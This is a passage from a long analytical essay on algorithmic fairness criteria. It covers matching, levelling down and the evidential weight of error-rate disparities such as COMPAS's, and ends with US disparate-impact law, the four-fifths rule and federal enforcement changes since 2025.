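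A simplified version shows how this could work, using the earlier judge who detains people with a 60% risk of reoffending and releases people with a 20% risk. Group A has 50 people at each level, while group B has 20 at the higher level and 80 at the lower. The false positive rate is 33% in group A and 11% in group B. Pairing each person with someone from the other group who has the same risk, and dropping anyone left over, leaves 20 high-risk and 50 low-risk people in each group. The false positive rate is then 17% in both groups, and the positive predictive value is 60% in both. The two criteria no longer conflict because the matched groups have the same base rate.

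Matching also reveals the jury's bias. Pairing black and white defendants whose cases are equally strong leaves 100 strong, 70 middling and 100 weak cases for each race. In these matched groups, the jury convicts 7% of the innocent white defendants and 33% of the innocent black defendants.

Fleisher raises three objections to matching. It resembles "individual fairness", the requirement to treat similar people similarly, and inherits some of its difficulties. It also depends on idealised assumptions that often fail in practice. Finally, the counterexamples to sufficiency still apply to the matched criteria.

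The last objection is right about some of the cases. The employer who hires only black men and white women still passes if one matches black applicants with white ones, or men with women, by their qualifications. Redlining is less clear, because the bank passes if the matching uses only postcodes, but not if it also uses incomes and credit histories. Someone has to decide which similarities are relevant, and that decision settles much of the question of fairness before anyone compares error rates.

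### Levelling down

If meeting a criterion doesn't make a system fair, forcing a system to meet one may not make it fairer. In *Fairness in machine learning*, Long (2020) describes a class whose two sections have false positive rates of 10% and 40%, although the teacher grades both by the same standard. To equalise the rates, the teacher would have to grade one section by a different standard or less accurately, which would give students a complaint they didn't have before.

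COMPAS could have met ProPublica's criterion in a similarly pointless way. Of the 1,488 white defendants in Broward County with no new arrest, it rated 349 as medium or high risk. If its developers had raised the scores of another 318 to that level, the false positive rate would have been 45% for both races. The 805 black defendants it wrongly rated as medium or high risk would have gained nothing. Philosophers use the term "levelling down" for making some people worse off for the sake of equality without making anyone better off.

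Castro describes a related case in which a tool uses a lower threshold for rating women high-risk, so that their false positive rate matches men's. In the earlier figures, the tool wrongly rated 40 of 120 harmless men and 10 of 90 harmless women high-risk. To match the men's rate, it would have to wrongly rate another 20 women high-risk. Castro objects that some women would then bear the consequences of what men do.

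Developers can also equalise false positive rates by making a tool less accurate, as Corbett-Davies and Goel did when they deliberately worsened their scores. Suppose the developer of the judge's tool removes the information that distinguishes 33 of the high-risk members of group A from 33 of the low-risk ones. All 66 now get a score of 40%, and the judge releases them. She detains only 17 people from group A, about 7 of whom would not have reoffended, so the group's false positive rate falls to 11%, the same as group B's. But those 17 are no more likely to reoffend than the 33 high-risk people she releases, about 20 of whom will.

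Fleisher thinks members of a group can reasonably complain when a developer makes a tool less accurate about them. But in this example, many members would welcome the change because it gets them out of jail. The people with the best complaints are the unlucky 17 and the victims of the additional crimes. If the group's average risk were above the judge's threshold, the same kind of loss of accuracy could put harmless people in jail instead.

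According to Fleisher, such cases go wrong because changing the evidence is different from changing what it is evidence of. A murderer who wipes the fingerprints off the knife is still a murderer. Fleisher calls changing only the evidence "news management", a term from the philosopher David Lewis, and compares it to a joke in a Terry Pratchett novel. Phrenologists thought skull shape revealed character, so Pratchett's "retrophrenologists" hit people on the head with hammers to give them the bumps of someone more intelligent. Raising white defendants' scores would likewise remove the disparity without changing what Fleisher thinks made COMPAS unfair, namely the heavy burden on black defendants and the history of policing behind their higher rearrest rates.

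An older example, which Fleisher takes from Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg (2019), involves word embeddings. These represent each word as a list of numbers, so that words used in similar ways have similar lists. Embeddings trained on ordinary text tend to associate some occupations with men and others with women. Gonen and Goldberg found that methods for removing this bias could hide it without eliminating it. For example, the list for "nurse" might no longer be closer to the list for "she" than to the one for "he", but still be close to the lists for other jobs people associate with women.

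### What happens when developers impose a criterion

How often fairness constraints level down seems to depend on the task and the method. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, blame levelling down on the usual practice of treating fairness as a smaller gap between groups. If a screening programme finds 90% of cancers in one group and 70% in another, its managers could close the gap by missing more cancers in the first group. The paper cites experiments by Zietlow and colleagues in which attempts to make image classifiers fairer lowered the true positive rate for every group.

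A similar result appears in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025). Adjusting thresholds to satisfy separation reduced accuracy by 13.3 percentage points, both in the whole population and for the worst-off combination of groups. Losses of this kind occur because the available data limits which combinations of true and false positive rates are achievable for each group. Separation requires the same combination for every group, so the system can't do better for any group than is possible for the hardest one to predict.

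Engelmann, Bernabeu and Storkey conclude in *Parity in predictive performance is neither necessary nor sufficient for fairness* that a comparison should account for how difficult each group is to predict. If a system could be right about 95% of one group and 80% of another, but is right about only 80% of each, it is equally accurate for both groups but serves the first much worse than it could.

Other experiments found that the disadvantaged group did benefit. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested eight bias-reduction methods on 44 tasks that used tables of data, such as predicting income, credit or reoffending. Depending on the method, the true positive rate rose by a large amount for disadvantaged groups in 22% to 88% of tasks and fell by a large amount for privileged groups in 25% to 63%. A positive prediction was the desirable one in these tasks, so the methods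 mostly moved benefits from privileged to disadvantaged groups instead of eliminating them.

Chen and colleagues also tried applying the best existing method only to the disadvantaged groups. Those groups still gained, the privileged groups lost nothing, and overall accuracy was about the same as with the method applied to everyone. *Achieving Fairness Without Harm via Selective Demographic Experts* (2025) presents another method that brings systems closer to separation without making them perform worse than unconstrained ones. Levelling down is therefore avoidable in at least some tasks. However, a higher rate of positive predictions isn't always a benefit, for instance to borrowers who then default.

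The organisation using a system often can't retrain it. Colleges, for example, usually buy the software that predicts which students will complete their courses, and can't change the model inside it. Advisers use the predictions to contact students at risk. *Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) used 168,550 student records from a public college in Ontario to test six methods that don't change the model. In the paper, a false positive is a struggling student whom the system predicts will succeed, and whom no adviser therefore contacts.

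The methods moved disparities around without consistently reducing them. Two methods helped groups that already had an advantage, because the researchers' implementations used a group's size to decide whether it was disadvantaged. Small marginalised groups remained poorly served. McConvey and colleagues call it "fairness theatre" when the figures on a college's dashboard converge but the mistakes that affect students stay the same or get worse. They simulated the restrictions using one college's data, so other colleges might get different results.

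An online advertising platform can meet a fairness criterion by offering less to everyone. In a simulation in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), a fairness constraint on who saw certain ads made men worse off and women no better off when there was strong competition from other advertisers. Requiring the platform to show as many of the ads as before prevented this. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) reports a similar problem with real ads. A system that Meta introduced to comply with a legal settlement reduced disparities on the settlement's own metrics, but it also raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw ads for opportunities.

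A fairness constraint can also change how people behave. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) models a firm that satisfies such a constraint by lowering its threshold for a disadvantaged group and raising it for an advantaged one. This can reduce the disadvantaged group's incentive to improve its qualifications and increase the advantaged group's. The result is theoretical and does not show how large the effect would be in a real job market.

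### When a constraint removes the cause

Fleisher still accepts constraints in some cases. Requiring calibration may make a system fairer if its bias comes from its training data and the main harm comes from the system itself rather than from an older injustice that it passes on. For example, a model trained mostly on white patients might underestimate black patients' risk of heart disease. Calibrating the model for both groups would correct the underestimates that were hurting black patients, as well as improving the statistic that revealed them.

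This works only if the developer calibrates the model for the right outcome. Calibrating the health-care algorithm more precisely for cost would have preserved its bias, while calibrating it for illness would have moved help towards the patients who needed it.

Imposing independence can also undo a bias in the data. In a hypothetical case, an employer has 100 male and 100 female applicants, and 50 of each can do the job. Its training data come from managers who recognised every able man but overlooked two fifths of able women, so the model recommends 50 men and 30 women. The employer then requires it to recommend men and women at the same rate. If the model also has test scores that identify the 20 able women the managers would have overlooked, it can add them to the list, and the constraint has corrected the managers' mistake. If it has no such information and picks 20 of the remaining 70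 women at random, only about six of them will be able to do the job. It could also satisfy the constraint by dropping 20 able men, which would help no women.

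## What a disparity is evidence of, and how strong it is

An auditor who finds a disparity should work out what it indicates before anyone tries to remove it. Fleisher's account compares how probable the disparity would be if the system were unfair with how probable it would be if the system were fair. Dividing the first probability by the second gives the likelihood ratio, and

odds of unfairness afterwards = odds of unfairness beforehand × likelihood ratio

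In an invented example, an auditor thinks that 300 of every 1,000 systems like the one she is testing are unfair. She expects unequal false positive rates in 90% of the unfair systems and 30% of the fair ones. She expects 85% of the unfair systems and 95% of the fair ones to pass a test of calibration by group.

| What she learns | Unfair systems like this | Fair systems like this | Probability of unfairness |
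|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 300 | 700 | 30% |
| False positive rates differ | 270 | 210 | 56% |
| The same, but base rates make this 90% likely in fair systems too | 270 | 630 | 30% |
| The system passes calibration | 255 | 665 | 28% |
| The system fails calibration | 45 | 35 | 56% |

The disparity has a likelihood ratio of 3, which makes unfairness slightly more likely than not. If the groups turn out to have different base rates, the ratio falls to 1 and the probability of unfairness returns to what it was before the disparity was observed. This example of undercutting defeat assumes that the difference in base rates isn't itself a sign of unfairness, which Fleisher would deny in the case of criminal justice.

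The result also depends heavily on what she believed beforehand. If she had thought only 5% of such systems were unfair, the same disparity would have raised the probability that this one was unfair to 14%. If she had thought 60% were, it would have raised it to 82%. Two auditors can therefore agree on how strong the evidence is and still disagree about whether the system is unfair.

Real auditors can't look these percentages up, because nobody has a collection of systems that everyone agrees are fair or unfair. The arithmetic is still useful because it makes them consider how often a fair system would produce the same result. It also shows when they are counting evidence twice. A second, independent finding with a ratio of 3 would raise the auditor's 56% to 79%. But false positive and false negative rates calculated from the same table are seldom independent, since lowering the cut-off for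 one group raises its false positive rate and lowers its false negative rate.

### Why passing calibration proves little

In the table, passing calibration lowers the probability of unfairness by only two percentage points, because most unfair systems pass too. There is good reason to think the same is true of real systems. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2019), in *The Implicit Fairness Criterion of Unconstrained Learning*, studied models trained only to predict accurately and proved that a model whose predictions are nearly as good as possible must also come close to satisfying sufficiency. For example, if its average squared error is only 0.0001 above the minimum, the frequency of the outcome at a given score differs between a group and the whole population by at most 4 percentage points on average.

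The same kind of training doesn't produce separation. Liu and colleagues show that as a model approaches the best possible predictions, its departure from separation stays above a minimum that depends on how much the groups' base rates differ and how unpredictable the outcome is.

They tested this on a standard data set of 48,842 people, using a simple statistical model to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. The scores were close to calibrated for men and women and for black and white people, even when the model had no access to sex or race. As the researchers added training examples, the departure from sufficiency shrank but the departure from separation did not. They found similar calibration in the Broward County data.

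A developer who trains a model on biased records will usually get scores that are calibrated to those records. Liu and colleagues conclude that calibration is an appropriate standard of fairness only where one would expect ordinary machine learning to be fair anyway. Passing base rate tracking is probably even less informative, since Stewart and colleagues proved that it is strictly weaker than strong calibration. Passing calibration would be more informative for a tool whose designers had chosen the weights by hand, because nothing in that process pushes the scores towards calibration.

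Failing calibration is better evidence. In the invented example it has a likelihood ratio of 3, the same as the disparity in false positives. But Liu and colleagues also show that calibration can fail just because a group is small. In the worst case, the error shrinks only with the square root of the number of training examples from the group, so a group with 100 examples can have ten times the error of a group with 10,000. Some scholars would call that unfair too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a sample can represent the population accurately and still include too few members of a minority for the model to work well for them.

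### What a fair system would show

It is harder to estimate how often a fair system would have the disparity. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, show that this frequency depends on what causes what. They use causal diagrams to work out which criteria the best possible predictions would satisfy when fairness is compatible with predicting accurately for every group.

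Suppose that, in each of two groups, an illness makes 80% of the people who have it cough, and 10% of healthy people cough too. Half of the first group and a fifth of the second are ill, and a tool flags everyone who coughs. Its false positive rate is 10% and its false negative rate is 20% in both groups. But 89% of the people it flags in the first group are ill, compared with 67% in the second. In this setting, we should expect unequal predictive values. Unequal false positive rates would be surprising, and would suggest that the tool was using group membership or that the illness had different symptoms in the two groups.

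If the features cause the outcome instead, we should expect the reverse. Smoking, for instance, causes heart disease, and may do so at the same rate in two groups with different proportions of smokers. Accurate risk scores based on smoking would then be calibrated for both groups but have unequal false positive rates, like the credit score in Fleisher's example. Predicting rearrest from someone's age and circumstances is probably more like predicting heart disease from smoking than like diagnosing an illness from a cough.

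A disparity in error rates is, by default, weak evidence of unfairness. *Resolving the Disparate Impact of Uncertainty* (Reich, 2021) shows that uncertainty alone often gives the group with the higher average outcome higher true and false positive rates, even if the predictions ignore group membership. This is related to the problem of infra-marginality.

Groups may also differ in how hard they are to predict, so Engelmann and colleagues would judge a model against what is achievable for each group. Nobody knows what is achievable, but an auditor can train another model on the same records for comparison. Suppose a tool is correct for 85% of one group and 75% of another. If the new model is correct for 86% and 84%, difficulty doesn't explain the gap. If it is correct for 86% and 76%, difficulty might explain the gap, although better data about the second group could still improve both models.

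Small samples can produce disparities by chance. Suppose a tool has a false positive rate of 30% in both groups, and an auditor checks 50 people from each group who did not have the predicted outcome. She would find a gap of 10 percentage points or more about one time in three. With 1,500 such people from each group, she would almost never find a gap that large.

How people enter the data also matters. A bank only learns whether someone repays if it lends to them. Pfohl and colleagues show that if selection depends only on the features the model uses, the best predictions for the selected people also work for everyone else. If selection depends on the outcome together with those features or with group membership, those predictions may be miscalibrated for the wider population, and this can't be detected from the data alone. This could happen if loan officers turned down applicants because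 of accurate hunches that they never recorded.

### Arrests in place of crimes

Unreliable outcome data can affect an audit in unexpected ways. Suppose 1,000 black and 1,000 white defendants are released, and 400 in each group reoffend. In both groups, a tool flags 60% of those who reoffend and 20% of those who don't. The police arrest 75% of the black reoffenders but 50% of the white ones, and in each group they are as likely to arrest reoffenders the tool flagged as those it didn't.

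| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 400 | 400 |
| Reoffend and are arrested | 300 | 200 |
| Flagged | 360 | 360 |
| False positive rate, counting crimes | 20% | 20% |
| False positive rate, counting arrests | 26% | 30% |
| Flagged people who reoffend | 67% | 67% |
| Flagged people with a new arrest | 50% | 33% |

The tool satisfies separation and sufficiency for actual crimes, but an auditor who relies on arrests will find that it fails both. She will also find a higher false positive rate for white defendants, although the police treat black defendants more harshly. This is because more of the white "false positives" did reoffend without the police catching them.

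If a developer trains a new tool on these arrest records, the tool will tend to give black defendants higher scores and so flag more of those who don't reoffend. Uneven policing can therefore cause a real disparity and also hide part of it in the audit. Learning that the records are biased makes the measured gap less trustworthy, but it doesn't tell the auditor whether the true gap is larger or smaller.

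Mayson (2019), in *Bias In, Bias Out*, separates distortion, where arrest records misrepresent who commits crimes, from disparity, where groups actually offend at different rates. More reliable records would correct a distortion but not a real difference in offending, which may itself have unjust causes. Mayson has elsewhere recommended predicting only arrests for serious violent crime, where the police have less discretion and the records are probably less skewed.

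### Choosing the criterion afterwards

A disparity is weaker evidence if someone picked it out after seeing all the results. The invented auditor from earlier expects 90% of unfair systems and 30% of fair ones to fail a given criterion. Suppose a critic tests three such criteria, independently of one another, and reports only that the system failed one. Nearly every unfair system would fail at least one of the three, but so would 66% of fair ones. The critic's report should therefore raise the auditor's probability of unfairness from 30% to 39%, rather than to the 56% that failing a single criterion chosen in advance would justify. With ten criteria, the probability should rise only to 31%.

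The criteria used in practice overlap, so testing ten of them isn't like running ten independent tests. But when base rates differ, the impossibility results guarantee that every imperfect system fails at least one criterion, so a company can advertise whichever criterion its product passes. A critic can similarly choose the cut-off and the groups, since a ten-point scale has nine possible cut-offs and most people belong to many groups.

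An auditor can avoid selective reporting by deciding in advance which disparity would be surprising in a fair system, as Fleisher's procedure requires, or by publishing every comparison. Selection doesn't make the figures less accurate, but a bad figure is weaker evidence of unfairness if someone searched through many comparisons to find it.

### Unfair algorithm or unjust society

When philosophers call a system unfair, some mean only the algorithm, while others include the society in which people use it. A disparity can be strong evidence of unfairness in one sense and weak evidence of it in the other.

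Hedden takes the narrower view in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*. He is concerned mainly with predictions, and thinks a predictive algorithm can be perfectly fair even if people use its predictions for nefarious purposes. Eva similarly distinguishes an algorithm's intrinsic unfairness from injustice in the world around it. On this view, if unequal schooling causes unequal rates of reoffending, an algorithm is not unfair for predicting that difference accurately.

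Hedden's description of unfairness makes it hard to separate an unfair algorithm from one that reflects unfairness elsewhere. He says that an algorithm is unfair to someone in virtue of their group only if their membership causes or explains how it treats them. In a footnote, he accepts that this could include cases where membership causes some other trait, which then causes the treatment. Suppose employers reject a man because he is black, and his unemployment then raises his risk score. His race helps explain the score, even if the algorithm has no information about race. This doesn't show that the algorithm is unfair, since Hedden gives only a necessary condition, but it means he can't rule out that it is unfair just by pointing out that the unfairness began elsewhere. He mentions that one could narrow the condition to cases where the decision-maker knows the person's group, which would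 exclude this example.

Fleisher rejects this way of separating the algorithm from its surroundings. Pfohl and colleagues agree that fairness depends on what happens when people use a model and isn't an inherent property of the model.

Under Hellman's idea of compounding injustice, even an accurate algorithm is open to criticism, though she accepts that other reasons for using it can outweigh the criticism. A court that detains people because of what bad schools did to them adds a further harm to the earlier injustice. The thermometer comparison therefore fails, because no one uses a flat's temperature reading to detain the tenant.

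For Hellman, it matters where the difference between groups came from. Eidelson (2021), in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, offers a rival explanation that focuses more on the effects of the decisions. He thinks the problem is that accurate predictions can help keep social and economic inequality aligned with race, which does harm. An auditor applying Hellman's view needs to know the history behind a base rate, while one applying Eidelson's needs to know how being refused a loan or detained affects people's later lives and the gap between the groups. Neither can learn this from error rates, although error rates help to show how many people are affected.

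Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach argue in *Proceed with Caution* that relying on algorithmic systems is procedurally unjust where there is background structural injustice, because the systems can't meet a necessary condition of procedural justice on their own. If they are right, an auditor who knows about the background injustice doesn't need to find a disparity to conclude that relying on the algorithm alone is unjust.

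### A middle position

Lazar and Stone (2023), in *On the Site of Predictive Justice*, argue that predictions are subject to moral standards separate from those for the decisions people base on them, but that the standards for predictions depend on real social conditions. They propose that a model is just only if nobody could improve its performance for systematically disadvantaged groups without a disproportionate decline for advantaged ones.

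This makes a disparity evidence of underperformance that the developer could have avoided. The injustice is less serious if the cause is an innocent statistical one, such as infra-marginality, and more serious if the cause is unjust. Lazar and Stone give the example of exam-supervision software that works less well for people with darker skin, partly because lighter skin is the default for cameras. It also matters who endorses the model, because a state or a large technology company does more to sustain an unjust arrangement than a small contractor does.

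Lazar and Stone agree with Hedden that the coin algorithm is fair, but think this tells us little about real algorithms. The coins have no history of injustice, nothing depends on the predictions, and an innocent statistical fact fully explains the difference between the rooms. They think the algorithm would begin to seem less fair if people had to play repeatedly for benefits and burdens under the same conditions.

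Lazar and Stone also explain why one shouldn't simply judge a model by the decisions it leads to. An official who justifies a decision by citing a prediction would be arguing in a circle if the prediction's merits depended on that decision. And developers who adjusted predictions to bring about a just society could bypass the democratic process. Lazar and Stone suggest testing a model's performance across a range of reasonable thresholds and letting the people with the authority to choose a threshold do so.

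The principle is more useful to developers than Hellman's or Eidelson's because it identifies what to look for and what to fix. But it leaves "performance" undefined, and a model can do worse for a group by one measure and better by another. It may also miss some moral differences between algorithms. *Evidence Without Injustice* (2025) compares two algorithms that both track crime patterns, harm some groups more than others and operate in an unjust society, yet seem to differ morally. It argues that neither compounding injustice nor predictive justice fully explains the difference.

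### Reading the COMPAS disparity

Chance can't explain the gap between COMPAS's false positive rates, which were 45% for black defendants and 23% for white ones. If the underlying rates were equal, a sample the size of ProPublica's would have a gap above 3.3 percentage points only about one time in twenty.

Base rates and calibration explain the disparity in false positive rates very well, however. Across both races, 62% of defendants with a medium or high rating were arrested again, as were 32% of those with a low rating. If these figures had been the same for each race, and every defendant had kept the rating COMPAS gave them, the false positive rates would have been 44% for black defendants and 23% for white defendants, almost exactly what ProPublica found.

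If we know how many people of each race received each rating, and that the ratings predicted rearrest about equally well for each race, we learn almost nothing more about the tool from its false positives. The same is true of Fleisher's credit score.

On Hedden's view, the disparity gives little support to the claim that COMPAS itself was unfair to black defendants. The small differences between black and white defendants with the same rating count against that claim, since 35% of black defendants with a low rating were rearrested, compared with 29% of white ones. The case against the tool would be much stronger if black defendants had been rearrested less often than white defendants with the same rating.

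Eva's criterion, base rate tracking, gives a less stable answer because the result depends on how the ratings are turned into numbers. When a medium or high rating counted as 1 and a low one as 0, the difference between the races seemed to be larger in COMPAS's ratings than in the rearrest rates. But if each rating counts as the share of people with that rating who had a new arrest (0.62 for medium or high, 0.32 for low), the average ratings differ by only 7 points, compared with 12 for the rearrest rates, so COMPAS's difference seems to be too small. The second method is closer to what base rate tracking is about because it treats the ratings as probabilities. However, COMPAS's scores only rank defendants relative to other people, so neither method is obviously right.

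On Lazar and Stone's view, we should first ask whether COMPAS performed worse for black defendants, and then whether a better tool was possible. COMPAS's ratings were correct for 64% of black defendants and 67% of white defendants, but it ranked defendants by risk about equally well within each group. Fleisher notes that researchers have matched its accuracy using only a few facts about age and criminal history, even though COMPAS can use up to 137. This suggests that the extra questions, such as those about employment and friends' criminal behaviour, add little accuracy that could outweigh any injustice they perpetuate. Other information might still help. In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, Hellman suggests letting a tool use race to decide which other facts to rely on. For example, unstable housing might predict reoffending for white defendants but not for black ones. If such a change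 made predictions about black defendants much more accurate, COMPAS's errors would look avoidable.

Fleisher and Hellman can draw a broader conclusion from the disparity in false positive rates, but most of the support for it comes from other evidence. If unequal opportunities and biased policing caused the difference in rearrest rates, as Fleisher thinks, that difference is evidence of injustice even without the false positives. The false positives add evidence of how large the burden is. If black defendants had faced the same false positive rate as white ones, COMPAS would have wrongly rated about 420 of them as medium or high risk, instead of 805.

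Fleisher also says that in a just society, we would expect a fair risk score to satisfy both calibration and equal false positive rates. This is a little too strong. Equal base rates would make it possible to satisfy both, but Hedden's coin example shows that a fair algorithm can still have unequal error rates if one group contains more clear-cut cases. More plausibly, a gap as large as the one in Broward County would be unusual in a just society.

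Better outcome data would help distinguish biased policing from real differences in offending. Hellman quotes figures from Northpointe's reply to ProPublica, in which 14% of black defendants and 9% of white defendants were later arrested for a violent offence. If Mayson is right that violent-arrest records are less skewed, distortion probably doesn't fully explain the difference in base rates. That would weaken the claim that COMPAS was wrong about how dangerous black defendants were, but not the charge of compounding injustice, which can apply to accurate predictions.

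Evidence about how judges used the scores could strengthen the case against the wider system without changing the assessment of the tool itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a study by Albright of judges who were free to depart from bail recommendations based on risk scores, and who were more likely to override a recommendation and impose cash bail when the defendant was black. If judges in Broward County did the same, black defendants were at a disadvantage that no analysis of the scores alone could detect.

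It is harder to say what would defeat the broader charge. Someone would have to show that the difference in rearrest rates had no unjust cause, or that other reasons for using the tool outweighed the harm of carrying the injustice forward. Fleisher would regard the first as hopeless, given the history of policing and segregation in the United States. But someone already nearly certain that the system is unjust can't become much more certain by learning the tool's false positive rates. The disparity should most change the mind of someone who was undecided about the system and didn't know that the base rates differed.

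## How courts and auditors follow up a disparity

American employment law has treated statistical disparities as a reason to ask questions since 1971, when the Supreme Court decided *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* The company required workers to have finished high school or passed a general intelligence test. Both requirements excluded more black workers than white ones, and neither was closely related to job performance. The lower courts had found no intention to discriminate, but the Supreme Court ruled against the company because it read Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 as prohibiting practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation". Lawyers call this disparate impact.

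### The three steps of a disparate-impact case

Raghavan and Kim's *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* describes how such a case proceeds. The claimant must first make a prima facie case, usually with statistics showing that a practice screens out one group more than another. The employer can then defend the practice by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the claimant can still win by identifying a less discriminatory practice that would meet the employer's needs but that the employer refuses to adopt.

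Suppose a warehouse hires only people who can lift 40 kg, and 70% of male applicants pass the test but only 20% of female applicants do. The gap is enough for a prima facie case of discrimination. The warehouse answers that its staff lift 40 kg boxes all day. The claimant then shows that a rival firm gives applicants a short lifting course before the test, at little cost, and ends up with staff who are equally capable and include far more women.

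The evidence account fits this exchange well. The gap is defeasible evidence against the warehouse. The weight of the boxes undercuts that evidence, since a fair warehouse with heavy boxes might have the same gap. The rival's course then restores it, because the boxes still explain why the warehouse needs strong staff but no longer explain why it hires so few women. In practice, Raghavan and Kim say, very few cases succeed by pointing to an alternative.

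The claimant also has to show what caused the disparity. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion, describes *Wards Cove v. Atonio* (1989), a case about an Alaskan salmon cannery. Most of the cannery workers were nonwhite, while most of the company's other employees were white. The Supreme Court held that this contrast did not make a prima facie case, because many innocent causes could produce it. The workers had to identify the particular hiring practices responsible.

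### Burdens of proof

Law and evidence stop matching when the evidence is balanced, because a court has to decide for someone and the burden of proof determines who loses. In *Wards Cove*, the Supreme Court also ruled that an employer only had to produce some evidence of a business reason, leaving the claimant to persuade the court that the reason was inadequate. Congress reversed that part of the ruling in 1991, so the employer now has to persuade the court that the reason is adequate. If the experts were evenly divided on whether the warehouse's lifting test predicted good work, the claimant would have lost in 1990 but would win today on the same evidence.

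There are good reasons for the 1991 rule that have little to do with how probable discrimination is. Employers have the records of how their staff perform, and claimants usually don't. But under this rule, a verdict against an employer may show only that the employer couldn't prove its case. Validating a test means showing by professional standards that it measures something the job requires. This is technical and expensive, so a small firm might lose even if its test is valid.

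An employer can also successfully defend in court a practice that some philosophers would call unfair. Suppose a high-school diploma had predicted good work at Duke Power, and black workers lacked diplomas because the state had given them bad schools. The company would have had a defence, but Hellman's objection that such a requirement compounds an earlier injustice would still apply.

### The four-fifths rule

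Neither *Griggs* nor the statute specifies how large a disparity must be. In 1978, four federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which included a rule of thumb that the agencies would generally regard a selection rate for one group below four-fifths of another's "as evidence of adverse impact". In Raghavan and Kim's example, an employer selects 67% of Black applicants and 90% of white ones. The ratio is 74%, below the 80% threshold. The employer would have had to select 72% of the Black applicants to meet it.

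Software companies often cite the four-fifths rule as a measure of legal compliance. Raghavan and Kim object that it was never a legal test of discrimination. The agencies wanted a practical way to decide which employers to look at, and they disclaimed in the Guidelines any use of the rule to resolve individual complaints. Courts have mostly declined to treat it as decisive, finding disparate impact for some employers above four-fifths and not for some below it. After finding disparate impact, a court still has to determine whether the employer discriminated.

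Raghavan and Kim also think the rule is a poor guide to which employers deserve scrutiny. Their examples show why:

| Employer | Higher selection rate | Lower selection rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hires 30 of 100 men, 20 of 100 women | 30% | 20% | 0.67 |
| Hires 3 of 10 men, 2 of 10 women | 30% | 20% | 0.67 |
| Very selective | 2% (white) | 1.5% (Black) | 0.75 |
| Takes nearly everyone | 90% (white) | 73% (Black) | 0.81 |

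The first two employers have the same ratio, but the second could reverse it by hiring one more woman and one fewer man. Courts therefore usually ask whether a gap is statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce one as large. Even the first employer's gap isn't significant by the usual standard, since chance alone would produce one at least that large more than one time in ten. With enough applicants, even a small gap can be significant. If a company accepts 50% of 100,000 men and 49% of 100,000 women, the gap is highly significant but may be too small to matter.

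The last two employers show that the ratio depends on how selective the employer is. If 10,000 people from each group applied, the selective employer would hire 50 fewer Black applicants than white ones and fall below the line, while the other would hire 1,700 fewer and pass. An agency that compared rejection rates instead would reach the opposite conclusion, because the selective employer rejects 98% of white applicants and 98.5% of Black applicants, while the other rejects Black applicants nearly three times as often as white ones.

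The Guidelines recognise that the pool of applicants matters. Suppose an employer hires 30 of 100 male applicants and 15 of 50 female applicants. It then advertises widely to women and hires 20 of the 100 who apply, while its hiring of men stays the same. It now hires more women, but the ratio of the female hiring rate to the male rate has dropped from 1 to 0.67. Conversely, an employer whose reputation discourages women from applying may have a ratio close to 1.

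Raghavan and Kim accept that comparing selection rates can help diagnose discrimination after the fact, but they worry more about developers who make equal rates a target. Companies that build hiring software often test a model for unequal selection rates, remove whatever data contribute to a large gap, and rebuild the model until it passes. This may be a sincere attempt to be fair, but it can also prevent anyone from making a prima facie case of discrimination. A developer can also choose the cut-off at which the groups pass equally often. Suppose a tool passes 60 of 100 white applicants and 60 of 100 Black applicants, but nearly all of its top 30 are white. If the employer interviews people in rank order and stops at 30, nearly all the interviews go to white applicants despite the equal pass rates.

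### Federal enforcement since 2025

The federal government has largely stopped using disparate impact. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies not to enforce laws against policies whose discriminatory effects are often unintended, according to Insurance Journal's *USDOT Rescinds ‘Disparate Impact’ Civil Rights Regulation* (2026). According to the order, as the Justice Department quotes it, this kind of liability creates "a near insurmountable presumption" of unlawful discrimination wherever outcomes differ. That describes the three steps poorly, since an employer that can justify its practice generally avoids liability. But defending a practice is costly even for employers who win, and Raghavan and Kim think this is also why employers try so hard to avoid a prima facie case.

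The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the law against discrimination at work, then abandoned a theory it had helped develop (Stemler and Prenkert, 2026, *The EEOC's Identity Crisis*). The Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for recipients of federal money in December 2025, and the Transportation Department announced the same change in June 2026.

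On 9 June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, told the EEOC that the Uniform Guidelines were unconstitutional. The Office accepts that Title VII allows disparate-impact claims, but only as a way "to smoke out intentional discrimination", so on its reading a disparity matters only as evidence of intent. Under *Griggs*, a disparity helps to reveal an arbitrary barrier, whatever the employer intended. Hellman disagrees with Babic and Johnson King over much the same question.

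The Office would also make the evidence easier to rebut. It presumes that hiring practices such as aptitude tests and background checks are job-related, and says an employer need only show that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose. Meeting that standard is weak evidence that a practice is any good. Suppose 40 of 100 employers with a disparity use a useless exam and the other 60 use a good one. If all the employers with good exams and 90% of those with useless ones can offer a plausible purpose, offering one lowers the probability that an exam is useless only from 40% to 37.5%. If validation would catch four-fifths of the useless exams and pass all the good ones, passing it would lower the probability to about 12%. Employers with bad intentions can also easily find a rational purpose, so the standard would be weak even if, as the Office could reply, the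 law is meant to detect bad intentions rather than bad exams.

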